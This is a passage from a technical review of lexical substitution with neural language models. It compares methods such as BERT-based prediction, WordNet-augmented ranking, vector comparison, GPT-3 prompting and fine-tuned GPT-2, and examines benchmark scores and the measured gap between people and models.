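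The similarity term makes results worse when a word has several meanings. For a "big, new garbage can", plain XLNet ranked all three human answers ("bin", "disposal" and "container") in its top ten. With the similarity term, the list included "could", "will", "cannot" and "may". The vector for "can" is the same in every sentence and mostly reflects the much more common verb. Arefyev and colleagues suggest choosing a different temperature for each sentence, but did not test this.

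Another way to supply the target word is to write the sentence twice and hide the word only in the second copy, as in "Let me fly away! Let me ___ away!" Arefyev and colleagues found that this worked surprisingly well for BERT-style models, though the similarity term nearly always did better. Another pattern they tried, "Let me fly and ___ away!", did worse than giving the model no information about the target. After a verb, "and" tends to introduce the next action rather than a synonym.

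Vladika and colleagues returned to the two-copy idea in 2025 with ConCat, which uses RoBERTa. It still produced antonyms, which they filtered out with WordNet. ConCat's P@1 on SemEval-2007 was 21.7, compared with 16.7 for their own version of the dropout method. Arefyev and colleagues got a far higher score from plain BERT, so the two groups' scores are hardly comparable.

They also asked 21 colleagues to choose among substitutes for 60 CoInCo sentences. When the colleagues could see the target word and had to pick a single replacement, they chose ConCat's word 62% of the time, compared with 45% for dropout and 25% for the CoInCo answer. (The shares total more than 100% because methods sometimes gave the same word.) When the target was hidden, they chose the CoInCo answer most often, at 41%. The respondents were few and knew the researchers, but their choices suggest that a method can score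 poorly against a benchmark's answers and still produce words people like.

### What kinds of words people and models offer

Arefyev and colleagues also compared the kinds of words that people and models supply. For each target word and substitute in CoInCo, they found the closest pair of senses in WordNet and recorded how the two were related. Besides synonyms, WordNet links words to broader terms ("vehicle" for "car"), narrower terms, and sister terms that share a broader term ("bike" for "car"). The researchers counted sister terms up to three steps below the shared term, so some are quite distantly related to the target.

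Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work, that most substitutes for nouns were synonyms or sister terms. Models gave fewer synonyms than people did. Adding the similarity term brought the models closer to people: they gave more synonyms and immediate broader and narrower terms, and fewer distant sister terms and unrelated words. Context2vec and ELMo gave two to three times as many synonyms once they had information about the target word.

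People's answers often fall outside these categories too. WordNet had no entry with the right part of speech for 18% of the adjectives and 25% of the adverbs in the pairs people produced, compared with under 7% of the nouns and verbs. Some of these were slips, such as the verb "glitter" for the adjective "bright". In the earlier version of the study, about 40% of the substitutes from two older systems without a neural language model had no such entry, partly because their vocabularies included misspelled words and they often changed the part of speech. The shares for BERT and XLNet were about as low as for people.

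The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Arefyev and colleagues took the top ten words from each model but all the words that people gave, about seven per target in CoInCo. The last few words on a model's list will probably be more distant in meaning. They also classified each substitute by its closest pair of senses with the target, regardless of the sentence. A substitute can therefore count as a synonym even if it belongs to the wrong sense, so a high share of synonyms doesn't guarantee a high share of good substitutes. For example, WordNet lists "solid" and "firm" as synonyms of "strong", but neither suits wine.

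### Adding dictionary knowledge

LexSubCon, the system that Michalopoulos and colleagues built, uses WordNet to supply the model with information about meaning. Instead of blurring the target word's starting vector, it mixes the vector with the average vector of the word's synonyms:

X′ = λ · X + (1 − λ) · X_syn

They set λ to 0.25, so three quarters of the mixture comes from the synonyms. They use synonyms for all the word's senses because WordNet may list only the word itself under a single sense. When they compared ways to present the target, the mixture had a P@1 of 40.8 on SemEval-2007, 2 points above dropout and 1.6 above leaving the word visible.

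LexSubCon also uses dictionary definitions. One model selects the WordNet definition that best fits the target word in the original sentence, and does the same for each candidate in the changed sentence. Another model turns both definitions into vectors and compares them. The final score adds the proposal score, the similarity of the definitions, the similarity of the whole sentences, and the score from Zhou and colleagues' check. The sentence-similarity model was fine-tuned on the SemEval-2007 trial data. LexSubCon also takes candidates from WordNet, so it can suggest words outside BERT's vocabulary.

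Adding WordNet to BERT, as LexSubCon does, can improve the suggestions. For "terrible" in "have a terrible effect on the economy", a plain BERT system suggested "negative", "major" and "positive", while LexSubCon suggested "horrible", "horrific" and "awful". For "return" in a sentence about land allowed to "return to its wild state", WordNet supplied "regress", which people had also suggested and BERT could not have produced. But WordNet doesn't always help, since people also gave "negative" as a replacement for "terrible", and it wasn't among LexSubCon's top three.

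Dictionary definitions help LexSubCon, but comparing the sentence before and after the change helps more. The full system had a P@1 of 51.7 on SemEval-2007. Removing the definitions lowered this by 3.1 points, and removing the Zhou group's before-and-after check lowered it by 5.1. Definitions alone scored only 32.7, partly because many candidates have no WordNet entry and get a zero. LexSubCon took about 21 hours to process SemEval-2007 on one GPU, compared with about eight for the group's version of the dropout method.

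### Comparing vectors instead of predicting words

Wada and colleagues argue that predicting words is itself part of the problem, and in tests on SWORDS they found faults that the earlier methods share.

Rare words are difficult to predict because BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries, and many are pieces of words. BERT splits "payer" into "pay" and "er". A model that fills one blank can't produce such a word, and even when a system allows several blanks, the word's probability is usually very low. This problem matters more on SWORDS than on the older test sets because SWORDS has many uncommon answers.

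Grammar also affects the prediction more than it should. In a sentence about "an increase in the conversion price", BERT's probabilities favour words that begin with a vowel sound, because "an" comes just before the blank. With the target visible, its top five were "increased", "rise", "enhancement", "increasing" and "addition". "Hike" and "boost" are good substitutes, and the SWORDS judges were told to ignore grammar, but BERT gives both words low probabilities.

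Wada and colleagues measured this by checking how many of the suggested words agreed with the article in front of the target noun:

| Source of the words | Agree with "a" (%) | Agree with "an" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT predicting, target hidden | 99.5 | 88.0 |
| BERT predicting, target visible | 94.2 | 56.0 |
| Wada and colleagues, using BERT | 88.4 | 24.0 |
| Wada and colleagues, using DeBERTa-V3 | 86.8 | 32.0 |
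| SWORDS answer key | 86.8 | 26.9 |

The figures for "an" come from only five sentences, so they are rough. The problem also occurs in Italian, where articles show a noun's gender. Predictions from an Italian BERT agreed with the feminine article "una" 92.5% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the answer key.

To avoid these faults, Wada and colleagues compare the target word's vector in its sentence with each candidate's average vector over many other sentences. For a target word x in context c and a candidate y, the score is

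S(y | x, c) = cos( f(y), f(x, c) )

where

f(x, c) = Σ_ℓ f_ℓ(x, c)

f(y) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_ℓ f_ℓ(y, c_i)

Here f_ℓ is a word's vector at layer ℓ of the model, and c_1 to c_N are sentences containing y. They used 300 sentences from web text for each of the 30,000 most common whole words. If a word consists of several pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors, so "payer" is as easy to suggest as "pay". The article before the target matters less, because each candidate's average comes from sentences with many different articles.

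A single average works badly for a word such as "can", since it would combine the container and the verb. The method therefore sorts each word's sentences into four groups by the similarity of their vectors and averages each group separately. The full score is

S(y | x, c) = max_k [ 0.7 · cos( f_k(y), f(x, c) ) + 0.3 · cos( f_k(y), f_j(x) ) ]

where f_k(y) is the average for the candidate's k-th group, and f_j(x) is the average for whichever of the target's own groups is closest to its use in this sentence. The method uses the candidate's best-matching group, so a noun sense can match even if the verb is more common. It also removes candidates whose spelling is too close to the target, because the vectors alone would often put "payer" next to "pay". Finally, it places the top 50 candidates in the sentence and ranks them again by how similar their vectors are to the target's at the same position.

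On SWORDS with BERT, this method had a strict F_a of 21.1. Word prediction with the target visible scored 19.2, even with a similar second ranking, and the dropout method scored 17.4. With DeBERTa-V3, a newer model, this method scored 24.5. Changing the model added 3.4 points, while switching from word prediction to this method added 1.9. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because DeBERTa-V3 was not trained to fill in blanks and earlier methods could not use it.

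Some of the new method's gain comes from finding more rare words. Word prediction with BERT found 121 correct rare words, while the new method found 241 with BERT and 429 with DeBERTa-V3. Rare words don't explain the whole gain, because the method still beat word prediction on F_c (32.6 against 30.4) when Wada and colleagues limited it to the 10,000 most common words.

The choice of layer also affects the results. Word prediction uses only the model's last layer, which is one of the worst for this task. In a version of the method that used one layer at a time and skipped the second ranking, BERT's strict F_c was 27.8 with the last layer and 34.6 with the sixteenth. The last layer prepares a prediction, so it probably holds less information about the meaning of the word already there. This may also explain why leaving the target word visible works less well than expected.

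The new method still suggests opposites. For "increase", BERT's top five words included "reduce" and "reduction", and DeBERTa-V3's fifth word was "reduction". Opposites tend to occur in the same kinds of sentences, so their average vectors are close. The second ranking also brought back some of the bias toward words that agree with the article, because it puts each candidate back in the original sentence, where its vector again reflects the article in front of it. For the Italian "una", the second ranking raised agreement from 66.7% to 89.2%.

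### Ranking by the meaning of the whole sentence

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Candidate Ranking for Lexical Substitution via Holistic Sentence Semantics*, work only on the ranking setting. Wada and colleagues had compared vectors only at the target's position, but a replacement also changes the vectors of the words around it. Hu and colleagues therefore return to something close to the 2019 check and compare every word in the sentence before and after the replacement:

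Score(s, s′) = Σ w_i · cos( f(x_i), f(x′_i) )

The target word has a weight of 1, and the weights of the other words add up to 1. The vectors come from the middle layers, which Wada and colleagues had found to work best, rather than the last four.

They tried setting the other words' weights with attention and with integrated gradients, which starts from an empty input, gradually turns it into the real sentence, and adds up how much each word contributes to the model's prediction of the target. Researchers disagree about whether attention shows which words matter. Integrated gradients has a firmer theoretical basis but takes more computing. In practice the choice hardly mattered. With DeBERTa-V3 on SWORDS, GAP was 64.3 with attention and 64.4 with integrated gradients. Giving every word a weight of 1 scored 62.2, and using the target's position alone scored 55.7.

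The last comparison overstates the gain. Wada and colleagues also compared only the target's position, with the same model and layers, but they calculated the similarity separately for each layer and then averaged. They got 62.9, so the improvement over the best earlier method is 1.5 points rather than nearly nine. Some of those 1.5 points may come from a difference in scoring, because Hu and colleagues left out candidates of more than one word, which Wada and colleagues report doing only for SemEval-2007.

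The main published scores are below. The re-run figures for the dropout method come from Michalopoulos and colleagues for the two older test sets and from Wada and colleagues for SWORDS.

| Method and model | SemEval-2007 P@1 | CoInCo P@1 | SemEval-2007 GAP | CoInCo GAP | SWORDS strict F_a | SWORDS GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, BERT, as published | 51.1 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 | – | – |
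| The same method, re-run by others | 31.7 | 43.5 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 17.4 | 53.5 |
| Arefyev and colleagues, XLNet | 49.5 | 51.5 | 59.6 | 55.6 | – | – |
| Michalopoulos and colleagues, BERT and WordNet | 51.7 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 58.0 | – | – |
| Wada and colleagues, BERT | – | – | 58.6 | – | 21.1 | 60.7 |
| Wada and colleagues, DeBERTa-V3 | – | – | 65.0 | – | 24.5 | 62.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, BERT | – | – | 58.6 | – | – | 61.3 |
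| Hu and colleagues, DeBERTa-V3 | – | – | 65.4 | – | – | 64.4 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Wada and colleagues raised the XLNet system's GAP on SemEval-2007 from 59.6 to 61.3 just by putting the candidates it could not score at the end of its list in random order. That gain is larger than the gaps between several of the methods.

With BERT, the re-run dropout method and the two most recent methods all reach a GAP of 58.6 on SemEval-2007. Progress on that benchmark since 2019 has come from newer models or from adding WordNet. But on SWORDS, better methods raised BERT's GAP, from 53.5 with the 2019 method to 61.3 with the 2025 one.

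Researchers also use substitutes from masked models to study words. Arefyev and colleagues grouped the uses of a word such as "bank" by the substitutes a model gives for each, which separates the river bank from the financial one. *DHPLT* (2026), a collection of texts in many languages for studying how word meanings change over time, provides the top 15 substitutes for 100 randomly chosen uses of each word. The substitutes come from BERT-style models rather than T5, another available language model, because T5 learned to fill in longer stretches of text and tends to return several words instead of one.

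## How do GPT-style models do when asked for replacements?

A causal language model cannot fill a blank in the middle of a sentence the way BERT can. Shi, Hauer and Kondrak (2024), in *Lexical Substitution as Causal Language Modeling*, give the example "I live in a beautiful house". With "beautiful" hidden, a GPT-style model has only "I live in a" to go on, and "flat" or "small town" would continue that just as well as an adjective would. In symbols, the model computes

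P(y | words before the target)

for each possible word y, which leaves out both the target word and everything after it.

The way around this is to put the whole sentence in a prompt and ask for the substitute afterwards. The model then computes

P(y | a prompt containing the sentence and the target word)

and the words on both sides of the target all come before the answer. The prompt also makes the model less likely to return the target word, as BERT does when the word is visible, because after a question about substitutes, repeating the word would be an odd way to continue.

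### GPT-3 with about twelve worked examples

Lee and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3 this way in 2021. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They put worked examples from the development part of SWORDS into the prompt, without training the model further. Each example had a passage with the target word between asterisks, a question asking for appropriate substitutes, and an answer listing every conceivable substitute from best to worst. In one, security agents "infiltrated" the bars of a small town to spy on airmen, and the answer ran from "penetrate" and "swarm" to "raid" and "breach".

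GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, enough for about twelve examples followed by the test passage without its answer. It then wrote up to 128 tokens, and Lee and colleagues took the order of the words as its ranking of the substitutes.

This set-up favours loose answers. The example lists include words that only one judge in ten would use, which prompts GPT-3 to offer similar words. Lee and colleagues also tried 18 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest F_c, the more lenient score. A prompt that listed only acceptable substitutes might have raised F_a, but they don't report testing one.

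Under strict scoring, GPT-3 had an F_a of 22.7 and an F_c of 36.3, compared with 15.7 and 24.5 for BERT with the target word visible. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-3, unlike BERT, was given about a dozen answer lists from the same benchmark, whose style it could copy.

GPT-3's most obvious fault was repetition. Only 13 of the 64 substitutes it wrote for "zone" were different, even though the chosen settings included a penalty for reusing tokens. Lee and colleagues removed the duplicates before scoring, which usually left a short list of fairly good words. Under lenient scoring, 76.0% of GPT-3's top words were conceivable, compared with 67.9% of BERT's. But GPT-3 found only 36.1% of the conceivable words it could have found, while BERT found 45.9%.

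The BERT systems and Wordtune more often changed the meaning, as with "league" for "zone". GPT-3 lost more points by offering words that nobody had judged. Under strict scoring, 39.2% of its top ten suggestions were conceivable words, so around half of its suggestions were probably missing from SWORDS. Some of those were bad and some, like "precinct", were fine.

GPT-3 also ordered its own suggestions better than BERT did. When Lee and colleagues had BERT reorder each system's list, the strict scores of Wordtune and the plain BERT systems rose, but GPT-3's F_a fell from 22.7 to 22.3. The share of cases in which GPT-3's first suggestion was in the answer key fell from 70.9% to 61.4%. They could not test GPT-3 in the ranking setting because OpenAI's interface gave too little access to the model's probabilities.

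### PromptSub: a small model with a lot of practice

Shi and colleagues went the other way and trained a much smaller model on the task. Their system, PromptSub, uses GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, mostly in its medium size of 345 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's. They turned each training item into a sentence that ends with the answer. For the example from the start of this report, it would read:

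The "match" in the sentence "they lost the match" can be substituted with "game".

During training, the model predicts only the end of this line: the substitute, the closing quotation mark, the full stop and an end-of-text marker. To get substitutes for a new sentence, the program stops the line at the opening quotation mark and takes the most probable words for the next position. This is similar to how BERT fills in a blank, except that the blank comes last. Shi and colleagues argue that the method works well because the model still predicts the next word, as it did in pretraining.

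Each training sentence has several right answers, and a line has room for one. Always using the most popular answer gave the smallest GPT-2 a strict F_a of 20.9 and an F_c of 39.9. Drawing an answer at random, with popular ones more likely, gave 22.0 and 42.3. The probability of drawing a substitute y that f_y people had offered is

P(y) = exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f)

where the sum runs over all the substitutes for that sentence. For "Let me begin again", six people had offered "start" and two "commence", so the formula picks "start" about 55 times as often, although only three times as many people thought of it. The training text was therefore only slightly more varied than with the first method, and the scores still rose.

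Adding the target word's position, part of speech and dictionary form to the training line had little effect on the smallest model, whose F_a went from 21.1 to 20.7 and F_c from 37.6 to 38.4. Shi and colleagues then let some of the training lines list up to ten substitutes instead of one, which raised F_a to 22.1 and F_c to 42.2. Adding the word's WordNet synonyms as well left the scores almost unchanged, at 22.0 and 42.3. These are single runs, so a difference of half a point means little, but the longer lists raised F_c by 3.8 points.

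In the best-known result, PromptSub's medium model reached a strict F_a of 24.0 and an F_c of 46.4, against GPT-3's 22.7 and 36.3. Those scores come from a version that Shi and colleagues call PromptSub+, which also trained on the 10% of the data they had first set aside for checking progress. Without that data, the model scored 23.2 and 45.4, about half a point above GPT-3 on F_a and nine points above it on F_c.

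The training data explains much of this. It combined the non-test part of SWORDS, the SemEval-2007 set, an older collection of substitutes called TWSI, and part of CoInCo. Lee and colleagues had asked that future systems not use CoInCo or the thesaurus at all, because SWORDS was built from both and they leak information about it. Shi and colleagues left out the CoInCo items that overlap with the SWORDS test part, so the model had not seen the test answers. But more than half of the acceptable substitutes in SWORDS came from CoInCo's workers, so a model trained on the rest of their answers can learn which words they tend to offer. It can also learn from the SWORDS lists how lenient the judges were, which is most of what F_c measures.

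So PromptSub had thousands of examples, while GPT-3 had twelve. The result shows that a small model given many examples can beat a large one given very few, but it is almost no evidence of which model understands sentences better. It also complicates the use of lexical substitution as a downstream test, because a fine-tuned model's score depends partly on what it learned in pretraining and partly on how much its new training data resembles the answer key.

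Making the model bigger helped only up to a point. Without the extra 10% of data, F_a was 22.1 for the smallest GPT-2, 23.2 for the medium and 23.8 for the large. With it, the large model scored 23.8 and the medium one 24.0. The larger models began to memorise the training set sooner, and there is not much labelled data. Shi and colleagues expected GPT-3 or a stronger model to do better with the same training, but lacked the computing power and access to test this.

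Some of PromptSub's errors come from being trained mostly on single words. For "take" in "That is why I cannot take payment", the key includes "accept" and "ask for", and PromptSub is unlikely to produce "ask for". Other errors look more like faults in the key. For "voice" in "Her voice had grown quiet", PromptSub's first choice was "sound", which is not in the key, although "tongue" is.

### Encoder-decoder systems: GeneSis and ParaLS

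Encoder-decoder models are a third kind, between BERT and GPT. The encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and the decoder writes the output from left to right. The decoder can use the encoder's output at every step, so it has the whole sentence available without any special prompt. GeneSis, a 2021 system, uses the encoder-decoder model BART. The encoder reads the sentence with tags around the target word, and the decoder writes a list of substitutes. Like PromptSub, GeneSis was trained on several substitution data sets joined together.

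The fairest comparison in Shi and colleagues' paper is with GeneSis, which they retrained under the same conditions as their own system. GeneSis scored 23.3 on F_a, about the same as PromptSub's 23.2, and 43.0 on F_c. PromptSub+ scored 46.4 on F_c, 3.4 points above the retrained GeneSis, though the paper describes this score as almost ten points above the previous best. Most of the gain over GPT-3's F_c of 36.3 therefore came from training on lists of substitutes, and only a few points came from the prompt template.

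ParaLS, built by Qiang and colleagues, finds substitutes with a paraphraser, an encoder-decoder model trained on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, so it needs no lists of substitutes for training. One English collection has more than 19 million such pairs. A paraphraser normally rewrites the whole sentence and may not replace the target word, so Qiang and colleagues force the decoder to begin with the original words up to the target. For "adapted" in "The books were adapted into a television series", the decoder must start with "The books were", and the most probable next words become the candidates. If a candidate is only a piece of a word, the decoder continues until the word is complete, so the method can produce rarer words that BERT splits into pieces.

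When only the beginning of the sentence is fixed, a decoder may skip the target and go straight to a later word. The second version, ParaLS★, therefore looks two or three words ahead and favours candidates that the rest of the original sentence can follow.

For "dry" in the sentence about Australia, where BERT's top substitute was "wet", ParaLS produced "desiccated", "drought", "arid", "dead" and "parched". "Drought" is a noun and "dead" is a stretch, but none of the five means the opposite of "dry". The paraphraser had been trained to preserve meaning. Its substitutes for "easy" were less convincing, with "simple" followed by "light", "good", "ease" and "facilitated".

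ParaLS★ beat the BERT-style systems on the older test sets. Its first suggestion was among people's answers 58.8% of the time on SemEval-2007 and 64.1% on CoInCo. Without its final ranking step, the figures were 54.3% and 57.8%. Shi and colleagues list its F_a on SWORDS as 24.9, which is higher than that of their own system, PromptSub.

| System | Examples of substitutes it learned from | Strict F_a | Strict F_c |
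|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, target visible | none | 15.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | about 12, in the prompt | 22.7 | 36.3 |
| PromptSub, medium GPT-2 | several data sets | 23.2 | 45.4 |
| PromptSub+, medium GPT-2 | the same, plus the last 10% | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| GeneSis, as Shi and colleagues retrained it | several data sets | 23.3 | 43.0 |
| ParaLS★, with its ranking step | none (paraphrases instead) | 24.9 | 40.1 |
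| Wada and colleagues' vector method, DeBERTa-V3 | none | 24.5 | 39.9 |

Apart from plain BERT, every system in the table has an F_a between 22.7 and 24.9, including a very large causal model with a dozen examples, a small one with thousands, a paraphraser and a method that only compares vectors. F_c varies much more, and the systems trained on lists of substitutes score highest. A system with a high F_c and an ordinary F_a has probably learned how broad the lists in the key are and is no better than the others at finding the words most people would choose.

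### Scoring word suggestions with a model

Newer models such as GPT-4 are further trained to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a substitute without giving examples. Liu and Henao (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking*, compared GPT-4 with their own models on a related task, smart word suggestion. The system must also decide which words in a sentence are worth replacing, and its replacements must be in the right grammatical form.

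Liu and Henao distrust the human answer key for this task. It contains 12,883 suggestions, of which 60.8% came from a single annotator and fewer than 5% from more than three. They replaced the key with BARTScore, a measure that uses the BART model to estimate how well one sentence paraphrases another:

M(X′) = Σ log p(x′_n | x′_1 … x′_(n−1), X)

X is the original sentence, X′ is the sentence with one word replaced, and x′_n is the n-th token of X′. BART takes X as input and assigns a probability to each token of X′ in turn, and the sum is high if each token is probable. Qiang and colleagues had already found that BARTScore alone ranked substitutes better than earlier methods on two of the older test sets.

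A model in training proposes candidates for a word, and BARTScore sorts them from best to worst. The training then minimises

L = Σ_k Σ_(j>k) max(0, s_j − s_k + λ(j − k))

where s_k is the model's own score for the candidate in place k, and λ sets how far apart the scores should be. The loss is zero when the model scores every better candidate above every worse one by a wide enough margin. Liu and Henao found that this taught the model to put its candidates in the right order but made the candidates themselves worse on average. They added a second term that rewards a higher BARTScore.

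Liu and Henao report that the resulting models outperform BERT, BART, LLaMA (a family of open models from Meta) and GPT-4. This is weak evidence about how well GPT-4 replaces words, because part of the evaluation uses BARTScore, which their models were trained to score well on and GPT-4 was not. Their test also compares a model's top suggestion with up to 999 other candidates from the same model and counts how many of those score higher. This can favor a model with one good suggestion and hundreds of bad ones over a model with many good suggestions. Liu and Henao also point out that the results of prompting depend heavily on the prompt's wording, which applies equally to GPT-3's score on SWORDS.

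### Models in place of annotators

A language model that is good enough at substitution could write or check the answer key. Two projects from 2026 use models this way, but to train other models rather than to test them.

Both projects start from a problem with next-word prediction. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) gives the example of a text in which "practice the following sun" is followed by "safety". A small Llama model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. Ordinary training rewards only "safety", because that is the word in the text, and pushes "protection" down as though it were a mistake. Causal language models are therefore trained to prefer one wording to its synonyms, which is nearly the opposite of what lexical substitution requires. Both projects instead reward the model for synonyms that also fit the sentence, which takes far more substitutes than people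 could supply.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, took the synonyms from the model they were training. At each noun, verb or adjective, they collected the model's 100 most probable next words. One method kept the words whose vectors were close to the original word's, and the other asked an instruction-following version of the model to choose the words that would not change the meaning. In describing the method, they mention only that people spot-checked the results. They also compared the trained models with human judgements of how similar two sentences are, and the match was closer than before, but this is weak evidence about whether any particular synonym was right.

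Conceptizer works on a much larger scale. Zheng and Shani collected 2.33 million occurrences of 172,925 English words from educational web pages. Candidates came from three sources:

- Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which had the sentence to go on.
- Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, which had only the word and its part of speech and listed synonyms for every sense.
- WordNet.

A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, then judged the candidates against the sentence and could add at most two of its own. It judged each occurrence three times because its answers varied, and a candidate stayed if any run kept it. About 1.84 million occurrences ended up with at least one synonym.

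Like SWORDS, Conceptizer starts with a broad pool of candidates and then has them judged in context. However, the judge decides whether a word could replace the target without changing the meaning, which is the criterion used in CoInCo, not SWORDS. Conceptizer is stricter than SWORDS in requiring the right grammatical form and excluding broader and narrower terms, but looser in accepting a word on a single yes out of three.

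The published answers for "safety" give some idea of the quality of the replacements. In "practice the following sun safety tips", the judge kept "protection" in all three runs, "prevention" in two and "care" in one, and it rejected "security" every time. Rejecting "security" shows some attention to the sentence, since the judge kept that word in 22 of the 25 sentences with "safety". But it kept "prevention" more often than "care", although few people would write "sun prevention tips" and "sun care tips" is quite natural. In a sentence about the safety assessment of herbal medicines, two of the three runs kept "protection", but a "protection assessment" of a medicine does not mean the same thing and may not mean anything.

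Zheng and Shani also give each synonym a weight, based on how often the judge keeps it across all the sentences collected for the word:

r = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of sentences in which the synonym was a candidate, and k is the number in which the judge kept it. "Prevention" was a candidate in six sentences and the judge kept it in four, so its weight is 5/8, or 0.63. The judge kept "care" in two of 25 sentences, so its weight is 0.11. A word has the same weight in every sentence where the judge kept it, so "prevention" counts for nearly six times as much as "care" in the sun safety sentence, where "care" is arguably the better word.

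Zheng and Shani do not report any comparison of the judge's decisions with people's, either in the paper or in its appendices. They acknowledge that their models are more prone to mistakes than the leading ones, and they list some known errors, including a misspelling, "safeguat", that the judge accepted. They present these as examples, not as an estimate of accuracy.

After training, the models gave more probability to the synonyms in new sentences. For the smallest Llama model, the typical probability rose to 0.464%, compared with 0.216% after ordinary training on the same text. But the same judge had chosen those synonyms, so a systematic error in its choices would also raise the score. Zheng and Shani accept this and call the measure a reference point, not the truth about meaning.

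Zheng and Shani also trained a second set of models on synonyms that belonged to other words. The models with the proper synonyms did better on science questions at all nine sizes, which suggests that the judge's choices are at least much better than random ones. But when the researchers gave extra weight to the original word alone, with no synonyms, the smallest model in each of the three families scored about as well on the same questions (59.45% against 59.22% for Llama, for example). Better answers to science questions therefore don't prove that the synonyms are good.

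Anyone could check gpt-oss-120B directly by giving it the candidates from SWORDS and counting how often it agrees with the human judges. Without such a comparison, a test whose answer key came from a model would measure how closely other models agree with that model, and would count mistakes in the key as theirs.

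## How large is the measured gap between people and models?

Almost every comparison between people and language models on this task uses human scores that Lee and colleagues published with SWORDS in 2021. There, "human performance" can mean either the second panel's judgments of ready-made candidates for 89 targets or the answers people gave from memory. Both pool several people's answers, so neither shows what one person would score.

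Lee and colleagues scored the second panel by treating the words it approved as a program's output and comparing them with the original judges' answers. The score therefore measures how much the two groups of people agree, and Wada and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit for any program.

### The scores of 2021

The table gives the lenient scores on SWORDS, with the precision and recall for each. If reordering a list with BERT raised its score, the table shows the reordered list.

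| Source of the words | F_a | Precision | Recall | F_c | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second panel | 48.8 | 43.9 | 54.8 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Recalled answers (CoInCo) | 34.1 | 24.3 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3 | 34.6 | 29.8 | 41.4 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 36.1 |
| Wordtune, reordered | 34.6 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 45.4 | 76.5 | 32.3 |
| BERT, target visible, reordered | 32.4 | 24.4 | 48.2 | 55.4 | 68.7 | 46.4 |
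| Thesaurus, reordered | 25.6 | 17.0 | 51.8 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Thesaurus, in its own order | 12.0 | 8.0 | 24.2 | 44.9 | 44.1 | 45.8 |

The second human panel beat every program on both scores. The closest programs were GPT-3 and Wordtune on F_a, 14.2 points behind, and BERT on F_c, 22.5 points behind. The claim that people substantially outperform existing systems is based on these gaps. The size of the F_a gap is a little uncertain, because in the older proceedings version the panel scored 51.6 and the best program 35.2, a gap of 16.4 points. The human score fell by almost three points when Lee and colleagues corrected the data.

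GPT-3 practically tied with people answering from memory on F_a, scoring 34.6 to their 34.1. Lee and colleagues concluded that some models might already help writers, since a writer looking for a word is usually searching their memory. On F_c, however, the recalled answers were 14.6 points ahead of GPT-3 and 8.2 ahead of BERT.

The precision and recall figures show how GPT-3 could tie on one score and lose badly on the other. The CoInCo workers found 57.0% of the acceptable words, slightly more than the second panel did, but only about a quarter of the words they offered were acceptable. GPT-3 found fewer of the acceptable words and offered fewer unacceptable ones. Its lists were also short. The figures imply that judges had rated only four or five of its words per target, too few to cover the long list of conceivable words.

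Of the judged words that GPT-3 offered, 76.0% were words at least one judge would use, compared with 76.7% for the second panel. By this measure there was almost no gap in 2021.

Listing its entries in their original order, without regard to the sentence, the thesaurus scored 12.0 on F_a, well below any of the models. When BERT reordered the entries to suit the sentence, F_a more than doubled and F_c reached 61.6, higher than for any program in the table.

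These are all lenient scores. Comparing GPT-3's strict F_a of 22.7 with the second panel's 48.8 would give a gap of 26 points instead of 14, but the published tables give no strict scores for people, because they could only choose from the list and so could not offer an unjudged word.

### The first choice

A writer may look only at the first suggestion, and Lee and colleagues also measured how often it was right. The second panel's favourite was right 87.6% of the time, which matches 78 of its 89 targets. The figure was 88.2% for the recalled answers, 73.5% for Wordtune after reordering, 70.9% for GPT-3, and 60.0% for the best BERT variant.

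"Right" here almost certainly means conceivable, which takes only one judge's vote. The thesaurus in its own order scored 63.0% on this measure, although only 8.0% of its top ten words were acceptable and 44.1% conceivable. The second panel's score of 87.6% therefore means that its favourite word had no support among the original judges in about one case in eight. It doesn't show that the panel nearly always picked a word most people would use.

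The first-choice scores also appear to count unjudged words as wrong, which puts the programs at a disadvantage. When BERT chose its first word from the thesaurus entries, all of which people had judged, it was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% when it proposed its own words. The difference must come partly from BERT proposing worse words and partly from its proposing words that nobody had checked.

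The second panel's 87.6% comes from only 89 targets and could easily be off by seven points either way, but GPT-3's 70.9% is still clearly lower. Later training on lists of substitutes did little to narrow the gap. Shi and colleagues report that, with most of their prompts, their smallest GPT-2 model's first suggestion was right for 72% to 73% of targets. Their other SWORDS scores are strict and have no human score for comparison.

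A harder test is to name the single word that got the most votes from the original judges. The second panel's first word matched that favourite only 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.3% for the recalled answers and 22.4% for GPT-3. People agree too little on the best word for the gap to be large. When a list of ten words only had to include the favourite, the second panel succeeded 92.2% of the time, the recalled answers 67.9% and GPT-3 45.5%, so the gap between the panel and GPT-3 grew from seven points to 47.

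### Ranking the same candidates

The ranking setting is a closer match to what the second panel did, because the model also has the candidates in front of it. Lee and colleagues reported these GAP scores on SWORDS:

| Ranking by | GAP |
|---|---|
| Second panel | 66.2 |
| BERT | 56.9 |
| BERT with the 2019 dropout method | 53.4 |
| GloVe | 49.7 |
| Random order | 32.7 |

GloVe, which predates BERT, gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Ranking candidates by their similarity to the target word's GloVe vector, without using the sentence, scores halfway between random order and the second panel. BERT's vectors, which change with the sentence, add another seven points. That left a gap of 9.3 points in 2021.

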